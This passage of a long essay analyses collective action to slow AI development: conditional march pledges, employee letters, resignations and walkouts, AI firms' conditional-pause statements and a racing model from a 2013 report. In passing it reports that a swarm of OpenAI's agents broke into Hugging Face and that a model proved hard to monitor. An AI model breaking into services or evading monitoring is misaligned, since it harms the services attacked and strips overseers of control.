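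Other readers objected to the place and the unknown date. One pointed out that most people who worry about AI safety live around San Francisco or London. The designer replied that no city could supply more than a few thousand marchers, so most would have to travel anyway, and that the point was to influence Washington. Another reader said that even with 30 days' notice he would be free on fewer than half of all possible dates. That problem would keep some willing people from signing, regardless of what they expected about turnout or success.

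### Marches without a condition

Other organisers set a date in 2026 without requiring a minimum turnout. A London march in February drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Pull The Plug, which helped organise the February march, counted 500 over the day. A later London march drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

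Michaël Trazzi said that nearly 200 people joined his march in San Francisco on 21 March, while Transformer put the crowd at anywhere from a few dozen to a couple of hundred. For the July march, Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites the San Francisco Chronicle's figure of over 200, rf-news' *San Francisco* gives about 350, and Financial Express gives about 400. Even the highest figure is 0.4 per cent of the 100,000 people the pledge requires.

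The autumn protests in the city were smaller. On 17 September, protesters marched from OpenAI to Anthropic's offices, next to a technology conference with about 43,000 visitors, and then to City Hall. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens. On 20 October, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI during a walkout that a new group, Irreplaceable, had organised across 50 American cities and campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). On 14 November, about 150 people gathered in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris as part of simultaneous rallies in some twenty cities, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

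The September and October protests were on working days, which may explain much of the drop. The other three San Francisco marches were all on Saturdays, with no clear growth in turnout between March and November, even though public alarm about AI rose sharply over that period. Anyone in San Francisco who expected a small crowd that autumn would have been right, although total turnout may still have grown, because the November organisers spread their effort over many cities.

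Organisers of unconditional marches have to persuade people to come without knowing how many others will. Before the July march, one supporter wrote an appeal to employees of AI companies who sympathised but hesitated. The supporter pointed out that the march was legal and had a police escort, and that an employer was unlikely to turn somebody down for attending. California law gives many employees some protection for political activity, though the supporter admitted that the risk was not zero. The supporter told employees who feared looking like hypocrites that their presence would carry special weight, since they understood the technology and were still asking their companies to slow down. Employees who feared standing out could agree to come only if ten colleagues went together, since the story would then be about employees attending and not about any one of them. That amounts to a conditional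 pledge with a threshold of ten, and it addresses both the risk to each person and their doubt about turnout.

### How the condition removes doubt about numbers

Suppose a woman would march in Washington if at least 99,999 others did, but expects only a few hundred. If someone announces an ordinary march, she and everyone who thinks like her stay home, so turnout is as small as they expected. But she would sign a conditional pledge, which takes about 30 seconds. If fewer than 100,000 people sign, she doesn't have to go. If enough people sign, she buys her ticket knowing that at least 99,999 others have made the same promise.

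The pledge can also work in a crowd where a cascade has failed. In the second of Mark Granovetter's imagined crowds, only one person acted, because nobody had a threshold of 1. Suppose the same 100 people are asked to sign a pledge that takes effect at 100 signatures. Each of them would act only alongside 99 others, which meets everyone's threshold, so all of them can sign, in any order.

A march of 100,000 people would also correct some pluralistic ignorance. The designer's main argument for that number is that, after seeing a crowd that size, anyone who speaks out about the danger would know she speaks for many others. A visible march would achieve this even if it did not win a treaty.

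The condition does much less for a person who doubts that even a full march would work. If we assume for simplicity that a smaller march achieves nothing, the chance of success is the chance of a full turnout multiplied by the chance that a full turnout brings a treaty. Someone who puts these at 10 and 50 per cent starts with a 5 per cent chance of success, which rises to 50 per cent once 100,000 people have signed, assuming they all come. If she instead puts them at 10 and 1 per cent, the same pledge raises her estimate from 0.1 to only 1 per cent, so she still expects to fail even though she no longer doubts the turnout.

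She has some reason for doubt. In April 2017 more than 150,000 people marched in Washington for action on climate change, according to the organisers' count reported in Good Morning America (2017). Their permit was for 100,000. About a month later President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. One march can't tell us how often marches work, and this one may have helped the cause in other ways, but it shows that a crowd larger than the pledge requires can fail to persuade a president.

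Akshyae Singh, who runs a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, thinks this kind of doubt is common in the field. He told Transformer that people in it rarely act without "absolute concrete proof" that something will be effective. No pledge can provide that proof in advance, however many people sign it. To persuade such people, the organisers would need evidence about what marches achieve.

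### Paying people to sign

A willing person might also not bother to sign if she expects the drive to fall far short, because she would give up almost nothing by signing but also achieve almost nothing. The economist Alexander Tabarrok addressed this problem in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). In an ordinary assurance contract, people agree to contribute to a shared benefit only if enough others agree too. Tabarrok proposed that the organiser should also pay the signers if the drive fails.

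For example, suppose that success is worth 10 to each person, whether or not she takes part, and that taking part costs 6. If the drive fails, nobody has to take part, and the organiser pays each signer 1. The contract binds everyone who signs.

| What the others do | Her payoff if she signs | Her payoff if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Enough sign without her | 4 | 10 |
| They are exactly one signature short | 4 | 0 |
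| They are more than one short | 1 | 0 |

If the organiser needs every person he invites, the others can never reach the target without her, so the first row does not apply. By signing, she gets 4 instead of 0 if everyone else signs, and 1 instead of 0 if anyone else refuses. Signing is best whatever the others do, which is why Tabarrok calls the contract dominant. Without the payment, both entries in the last row would be 0, and a group of pessimists could all decline to sign without any of them making a mistake.

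The incentive to free ride in the first row returns when the organiser invites more people than he needs. If enough others sign, a non-signer gets 10 and a signer gets 4. The drive can still succeed. If exactly the required number sign, no signer wants to withdraw, because her payoff would fall from 4 to 0, and no non-signer wants to join, because his would fall from 10 to 4. But the contract does not determine who signs, and everyone would prefer to free ride.

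In a large group, the payment also attracts people who expect the drive to fail. The chance that the others are exactly one signature short is tiny, so we can ignore it. If a is the chance that enough others sign, signing gives a person about 4a + (1 − a), and not signing gives her 10a. Signing is better only if a is below one-seventh, or about 14 per cent, so a person who calculates this way loses her reason to sign as the drive begins to look likely to succeed.

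The march invites everyone but needs only 100,000 people, so it has this problem. Promising each signer $5 if the drive failed could also cost the organisers nearly $500,000, and people who don't care about AI could sign just to collect the money. The contract would suit a small group better, such as a team of AI researchers considering a walkout, because the organiser might need all of them.

Tabarrok's calculation leaves out the value a person places on the act itself, which the decision rule calls S. If marching is worth more than 6 to her in itself, she prefers it to free riding even when enough others have signed. One such person, a reader of the LessWrong post, said he would drop what he was doing and fly to Washington for a march of 100,000, though not for one of 10,000. An unpaid pledge may be enough for him, because he wants to be there.

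### The Free State Project

Even when a conditional pledge reaches a large target, far fewer people may act on it than signed it. In 2001 Jason Sorens, then a graduate student in political science, proposed that American libertarians gather in one small state, where they could influence politics. Members of his Free State Project promised to move within five years of the 20,000th signature. In 2003 the early members voted for New Hampshire.

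The project reached 20,000 signatures in February 2016, about 15 years after it began. About 2,000 members had already moved without waiting for that number. The five-year deadline for signers to move passed in February 2021, and by 2022 the project counted a little over 6,000 people who had moved, less than a third of the number who had promised.

If signers of the Washington pledge kept their word at the same rate as the libertarians, 100,000 pledges would produce about 30,000 marchers. The rate could be higher, because moving house is a much greater sacrifice than a weekend in Washington, or lower, because the libertarians had five years to arrange their move and the marchers might get a month. The libertarians who moved did elect some of their own members to the state legislature, so a pledge that most people break can still achieve something. Such a pledge would be less useful for a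 march if the organisers are right that a small crowd sends the wrong message.

The early movers bear on the claim that people stay out because they doubt others will join. Their written pledge didn't require them to move until 20,000 people had signed, but they moved before then. Most of the other signers stayed where they were even after the project reached 20,000 signatures. The promised numbers evidently didn't decide the matter for either group, though some of those who stayed may have doubted that the other signers would really come.

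### Broken promises, the threshold and the counter

Nothing enforces the Washington pledge. Kickstarter can charge backers' cards when a project reaches its target, but organisers can't make signers march. The free-riding problem therefore returns even if the drive reaches 100,000 signatures, since each signer can reason that the other 99,999 will manage without her. The count may also include duplicates. One early supporter said he had entered his name and email address twice and did not know whether the page had counted both. Organisers could test commitment by asking for a deposit and returning it at the march, but fewer people would then sign.

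Choosing the threshold is harder. One reader suggested starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco, because a first march makes the next one easier. He cited Moscow in 2011, where by his figures a rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people led to one about twice as large, because people had seen that it was safe to attend. The designer first answered that marches of 10,000 achieve almost nothing, then withdrew the remark and gave other reasons for aiming at 100,000 from the start. The designer expected a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000, did not want to ask famous supporters for the same favour twice, and thought people would accept one big request more easily than a series.

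Another reader doubted that small protests do harm. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone at 15, and if it had failed, hardly anyone would have heard of it. The reader added that if small protests damaged a cause, its opponents would stage them. Soares spoke at the March protest in San Francisco, so he presumably does not think that a crowd of at most a couple of hundred people does more harm than good.

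A lower number would also be enough in Granovetter's second crowd. If a pledge took effect at three signatures, the person with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 could all sign, and their action would bring in the person with threshold 3 and then everybody else. But this works only if there are people at every step. If a few thousand people would march however many others came, and the rest would march only with 100,000 others, a pledge of 10,000 would fail too. The organisers could avoid guessing by asking each signer how many others she needs, then calling the largest march that the answers support. In 1961, British campaigners against nuclear weapons collected pledges for a far smaller number.

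Finally, the page displays its running total. The designer wanted to pass 1,000 because that seemed the minimum at which people might think the march could happen, and hoped the count would then snowball. It did pass 1,000, but a visitor who sees 1,056 out of 100,000 could just as easily conclude that the march will never happen. Visitors may also mistake the total for a count of everyone willing to march, but it leaves out people who have never heard of the pledge, reject the book's wording or cannot commit to an unknown date. Because of these omissions, the low total is only weak evidence against the idea that many people would march if enough others did.

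A pledge that falls short of its target produces no march, while a small march at least puts some people on the street. At the November protest in San Francisco, a Berkeley student quoted in Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* compared the movement to a whisper. She said if the protesters stopped, there would be silence, but if they all kept whispering together, they would make a lot of noise.

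## Letters, threats to quit and walkouts by employees of AI companies

Employees can disrupt an AI company more than protesters who block its door for an afternoon, because employees can stop doing the work. We also know roughly how many people each company employs, so we can estimate what share of those who could have acted did.

The table compares four episodes. Nobody asked the participants beforehand how likely they thought success was, so the fourth column is a judgement based on what they knew at the time.

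| Episode | Number taking part | Cost to each | Chance of success they could expect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | About 4,000 signed a letter (roughly 5% of staff); about a dozen resigned | Little for signers, a job for the dozen | Uncertain | Google did not renew the contract |
| Threat to leave OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | Little, as Microsoft offered them jobs | High once most had signed | Sam Altman returned as chief executive |
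| Project Nimbus sit-ins, Google, April 2024 | Dozens (well under 0.1% of staff) | About 50 lost their jobs and nine were under arrest for a time | Low | Google kept the contract |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,100 (about 4% of staff at three companies) | Almost none | Good for attracting attention, unclear for the request itself | Company endorsements, but no agreed way to slow down by December |

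### Two protests at Google

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google joined it in 2017. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned, according to the news site Gizmodo. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

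The signers and the dozen who resigned wanted the same thing from their company during the same months, yet more than 300 people signed for each one who left. The obvious explanation is that resigning is a far greater sacrifice than signing. Different expectations of success can hardly explain a gap this large, since a resignation probably puts at least as much pressure on an employer as a signature.

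Google could afford to lose the contract, which was reportedly worth at least $9 million to a company with revenue of about $110 billion a year, although executives had hoped it would lead to larger ones. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google also published principles that, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, included a promise not to develop technologies designed to cause harm. It dropped its promise about weapons in 2025. The researcher Alex Turner has since left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon deal that permits "killer drones", according to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*.

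Project Nimbus was a bigger contract, a $1.2 billion deal for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees who opposed it held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. The Sunnyvale group occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine of the protesters that evening. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The organisers said some of the 50 had only been standing nearby, while Google said everyone it dismissed had been disruptive.

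The participants had little reason to expect success or leniency. Employees had been petitioning against Nimbus since 2021 without result, and a month before the sit-ins Google had dismissed an engineer who interrupted an executive's speech about Israel's technology industry. The low turnout fits the claim that people stay out when success seems unlikely, but it fits equally well with fear of losing one's job. Because the chance of success was low and the risk of dismissal was high, we can't tell from this episode which mattered more.

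### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and then resigned. Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement for his return.

The employees could easily have carried out their threat, because Microsoft had said it would hire all of them, and their departure would have left the directors with almost no company. Each new signature made the threat more credible and the next signature safer. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed. Staff also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was unlikely to go ahead after a mass departure.

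Nearly all the staff of a leading AI company can therefore act together within a weekend when they expect to win and have another job to go to. These employees were threatening to do the same work for a different employer, so the episode is weak evidence of how many would give up pay or shares to slow that work down.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked of its signers

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

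The statement does not commit its signers to any action, such as stopping work, refusing a task or leaving if the government does nothing. News reports, including Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described it as a call to slow down, but it requested only the means to do so later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz admired this wording because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported wider disagreement among signers. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic in a crisis.

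Signing was very safe, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement and the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, so some people evidently still worried about who might see their names.

According to one set of figures Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The other 96 per cent did not necessarily oppose it. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and recruiters, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, and the number of signatures was still rising. The programmer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324.

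One signer, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, valued the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The list of names could correct a mistaken belief among the companies' staff that few colleagues shared their views, but it could not show how many signers would accept a loss.

The signers addressed their request to the US government, which gave a mixed response. Several members of Congress called for regulation in September, but President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would benefit only China, according to NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls*. The companies did more. By early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators (outside inspectors who work within the company) and had proposed a way to measure how fast its models improve. Amodei had set out what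 he thought legislation should contain. These steps might one day help to control the pace of frontier AI development, but none of them is the international effort that the signers requested.

### Jacob Coxon leaves alone

Jacob Coxon, then 27, had worked on making models more capable since 2023, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. The company went public that November, so he gave up shares that would soon have had a market price.

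He does not seem to have calculated his chance of success. In an interview reported in The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he called the decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, from the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), relays New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left the leading AI companies. One of them described a four-step plan: not wanting to take part, quitting, probably telling everybody, and a last step that this person had no idea about. Someone who leaves with such a plan is acting on S, the value of the act regardless of its outcome.

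Coxon's posts drew more than 115 million views, according to Antonin. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that this was "what we've all been saying". Members of that chat already knew they agreed, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain why they had kept quiet in public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, told the newspaper that researchers had been afraid of seeming too alarmist.

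Some of them then spoke because Coxon had. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, began a post with "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar warnings that week. Hubinger's post is better evidence of a cascade than the resignations are, because he was openly answering Coxon, though he kept his job. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit in October. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying he was "joining a parade of former colleagues". He knew that others had left, but he may have gone for his own reasons, and he worried much less than Coxon about extinction.

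Earlier resignations over safety had less effect than Coxon's, including those of Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic earlier in 2026. Coxon was less senior than some of these researchers, but his timing was better. He left two months after the Hugging Face attack and days after OpenAI launched Astra, a model it admitted it was struggling to monitor. Someone thinking of resigning can't know whether people will notice. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of rival companies agreed, but they were also responding to the summer's incidents.

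The writer Scott Alexander fears that such resignations will backfire. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that without one, survival may depend on how many people who take the danger seriously still work at the leading companies. Mowshowitz answers that the two strategies mostly help each other. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), arguing that having the careful companies race ahead for safety's sake is in practice the same plan as racing for dominance. Alexander's worry applies more to a safety researcher than to someone like Coxon, whose job was to make the models more powerful. Even for a safety researcher, much depends on whether they had any influence to lose.

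### "If I leave, someone else will do the work"

The most common argument against resigning is that the company will hire someone equally good, so the work will continue and the person who quit will have lost her salary for nothing. This is a doubt about whether resigning changes anything, and in some conditions it is correct.

Suppose a company has 100 equally good researchers, and 20 more just as good are ready to join. If one researcher leaves, the company replaces her and loses only some time. If 60 leave together, it can replace only 20 of them and is 40 short. A researcher's departure therefore shrinks the company's research staff only if at least 20 of her colleagues leave too.

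If a walkout has no effect until twenty researchers have left, a researcher who expects ten colleagues to leave is right that her own resignation would be futile. She would be wrong to think so if she expected thirty. This is close to an assurance problem, but it differs from the sit-in that needed 1,000 people, where one more protester changed nothing once the thousandth had sat down. Each departure after the twentieth removes another researcher, so someone who is sure the walkout will be large still has a reason to join it.

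Real companies seldom meet the conditions of the argument that anyone who quits will be replaced, even when only one person leaves. A substitute takes time to hire and train and may be less able. If she comes from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, and because skilled people are few, some company eventually has to hire a weaker candidate or leave a post empty. A resignation can also discourage others from joining. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make talented people harder to hire and keep. The argument also covers only a person's labour. Anthropic could presumably find someone else to do Coxon's research, but that would not undo the effect of what he said.

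A walkout meant to slow the AI race has to include several companies at once. If every researcher at Anthropic walked out, OpenAI and Google could carry on, as other contractors did with Project Maven after Google withdrew.

### A conditional walkout

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, tries to arrange this. It starts from the idea that researchers keep working on technology that worries them partly because each feels powerless to change its course alone. It takes inspiration from biologists who agreed to stop their own work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

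Under a proposed conditional pledge, each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every leading company also sign. The proposer leaves K and N open and suggests seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, strike, or come to work and agree to do only safety research. The first step would be a survey asking researchers whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what prevents them.

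If the survey found enough support, a secure website would collect the pledges. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would publish the names only if the pledge took effect. Until then, it would show only the total for each company, without naming the company. The proposer thinks even these totals would impress governments more than another open letter, because the signers would be prepared to lose something. If few people signed, that would be evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself.

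The survey would test whether the people best placed to slow AI down stay out of collective action because success seems unlikely. That explanation would gain support if most of those unwilling to walk out said that too few colleagues would join or that a walkout would change nothing, and lose some if they mentioned their visas and mortgages instead. Their answers would only be predictions about themselves, and such predictions can be wrong. Most people who signed the Free State Project's pledge to move to New Hampshire never moved.

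A condition that N people must join at every company lets the least willing workforce block action by all the others. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing from "Pacing the Frontier", according to Mowshowitz, although signing that letter required no sacrifice. Leaving xAI out would make the condition easier to meet but would also give xAI a chance to catch up. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff as well. Researchers in China may face government scrutiny as well as the risk to their jobs.

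Many researchers in the United States risk more than a few months' pay. Someone on an H-1B work visa who loses her job has 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her. The proposer cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the country was educated abroad, though some are now citizens or permanent residents.

The website would also have to check that each signer works where she says, without her employer finding out. The obvious check is to email her work address, but the employer can read that email, and the proposer knows of no method without risk. In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander warns that AI companies look for leakers by counting how often each employee has opened a document that later leaks. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of leaking. Alexander believes the accusations were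 false.

Under American labour law, as Alexander explains it, a company may not dismiss people for organising or for striking over working conditions, though it may hire replacements during the strike. A demand to slow AI to protect humanity does not count as a demand about working conditions, but one about AI taking over the researchers' own jobs probably would. The demand about jobs might also appeal to colleagues who do not fear extinction.

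He thinks scarcity protects them better than the law does, because no company wants to dismiss dozens of researchers who are each worth tens of millions of dollars to it. The Nimbus dismissals do not refute this, since Google had about 180,000 employees and could easily replace 50 of them. But the dismissals suggest that N should depend more on how many researchers a company could replace than on how many people it employs.

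Employees might also be able to make agreements that their employers cannot. AI companies fear that competition law would forbid them to agree on a slowdown, but negotiations between unions attract less scrutiny. Alexander imagines OpenAI's researchers refusing to build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor, after Anthropic's researchers promise to do the same. He concedes that this may be on the edge of legality. But declining one project is a much smaller step than a walkout, because everyone stays in work.

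All of these plans depend on the companies still needing their researchers. One commenter on the walkout proposal suggested that progress may already depend more on computing power than on people. The proposer replied that the companies still need their staff, but that employees may not be able to use this as leverage for much longer. Alexander thinks that AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. In the example of the company with 100 researchers, AI systems would then add to the 20 substitutes, and once there were 60 substitutes, all 60 researchers could walk out together without slowing the company down.

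## AI companies that say they would pause if their rivals did

The heads of AI companies give much the same reason for carrying on as employees give for not resigning, which is that somebody else would do the work. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would join it. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the same gathering that he would also prefer slower progress, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He added that if the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, the question would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

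A month later, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The policy sets out the precautions Anthropic will take as its models become more capable, and earlier versions committed the company to stop if those precautions fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), so a pause is least likely when competition is tightest.

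### One demand and four answers

Stop the AI Race, the group behind Michaël Trazzi's marches, asks the head of each major company to promise publicly to pause if all the others credibly do the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined the July march because it had an actual objective that the companies could conceivably meet. He also quotes the closest thing to an answer from Anthropic, whose in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Developers would first need systems for checking on each other, which the institute promised to research. The march's organisers reply that expecting to pause is not the same as committing to it.

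In September, Amodei moved some way towards the protesters' position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he explicitly did not call for a halt. He changed his view because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others to do the same.

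The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He added that it could address safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also agreed with Amodei, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Some leaders elsewhere in the industry bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

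OpenAI's proposal of 22 November looks more like a conditional pause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" that developers would agree not to cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, perplexity has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for an OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), which gives these figures, found no mention of any other developer agreeing to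 the plan.

| Company | Nearest statement to the promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It expects that it would slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did | It has not committed to this, and nobody has built the systems for checking |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis thinks he would support a pause that everyone joined | He gave an opinion and did not commit the company |
| OpenAI | It proposes limits that all developers would promise not to cross | The developers have yet to agree on a limit or a milestone |
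| SpaceXAI | Musk agreed with the call to slow down | He expects research to continue |

None of these is the promise the marchers want, and Amodei has since moved further from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

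The first reason disappears if China pauses as well, but the other two remain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters, and presumes that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei differs from a sympathiser who skips a sit-in because she expects it to fail, since he would not want a complete halt even if it could succeed. He does seem to want a slowdown, and doubt about his rivals could hold him back from pursuing one.

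### Would they stop if they trusted each other?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) explains that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance problem, so it does not show which one the companies face. The two differ in what a company would do if it were sure that the others had stopped.

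At Davos, Amodei said he thought that he and Hassabis could settle the matter by talking, which fits an assurance problem. But he thought China would be hard to hold to an agreement, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

A conditional promise to stop helps in both an assurance problem and a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, two companies get 4 each if both stop and 2 each if both race, while a company that stops alone gets 0. Suppose each can make a binding promise to stop if the other makes it too. A company that promises gets 4 if its rival also promises, and otherwise 2, because then both race. A company that refuses gets 2 whatever its rival does. Promising is therefore never the worse choice, even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company that races alone gets 5. The games differ only after the promises take effect. In an assurance problem neither company wants to break its promise,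 but in a prisoner's dilemma each would gain 1 by secretly training a new model, so somebody has to inspect them and punish cheating.

This is why the word "credibly" matters so much in the marchers' demand. A company might refuse to make a promise that would bind it only if everyone else made it too because it would rather race than have everyone stop. Another explanation is Geoffrey Irving's point that such a promise could oblige a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. A third is that the promise would hurt the company even if its rivals didn't make it, since it implies that the work is dangerous, and investors, staff and regulators would hold the company to that.

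### Racing to the Precipice

The two games treat racing as a yes-or-no choice, but a company can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is about how much care competitors would take.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, which settles the outcome for everyone. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Its enmity towards the others, e, is 0 if it does not care who wins and 1 if it thinks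 losing is as bad as a disaster. A larger µ makes skill matter more compared with risk-taking, because dropping precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. They then all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and letting an equally careful rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/µ. But its own victory has become more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

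s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise more teams or more enmity mean fewer precautions.

If each team knows its own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones, because they are unlikely to win without taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. When the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can draw level by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. The runner-up would want to do this if s − Δ were greater than s(1 − e), the value to it of letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety no higher than Δ/e, so when the top two teams are nearly level, the winner takes almost no precautions.

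The next table uses these formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1, meaning that skill matters a good deal but each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

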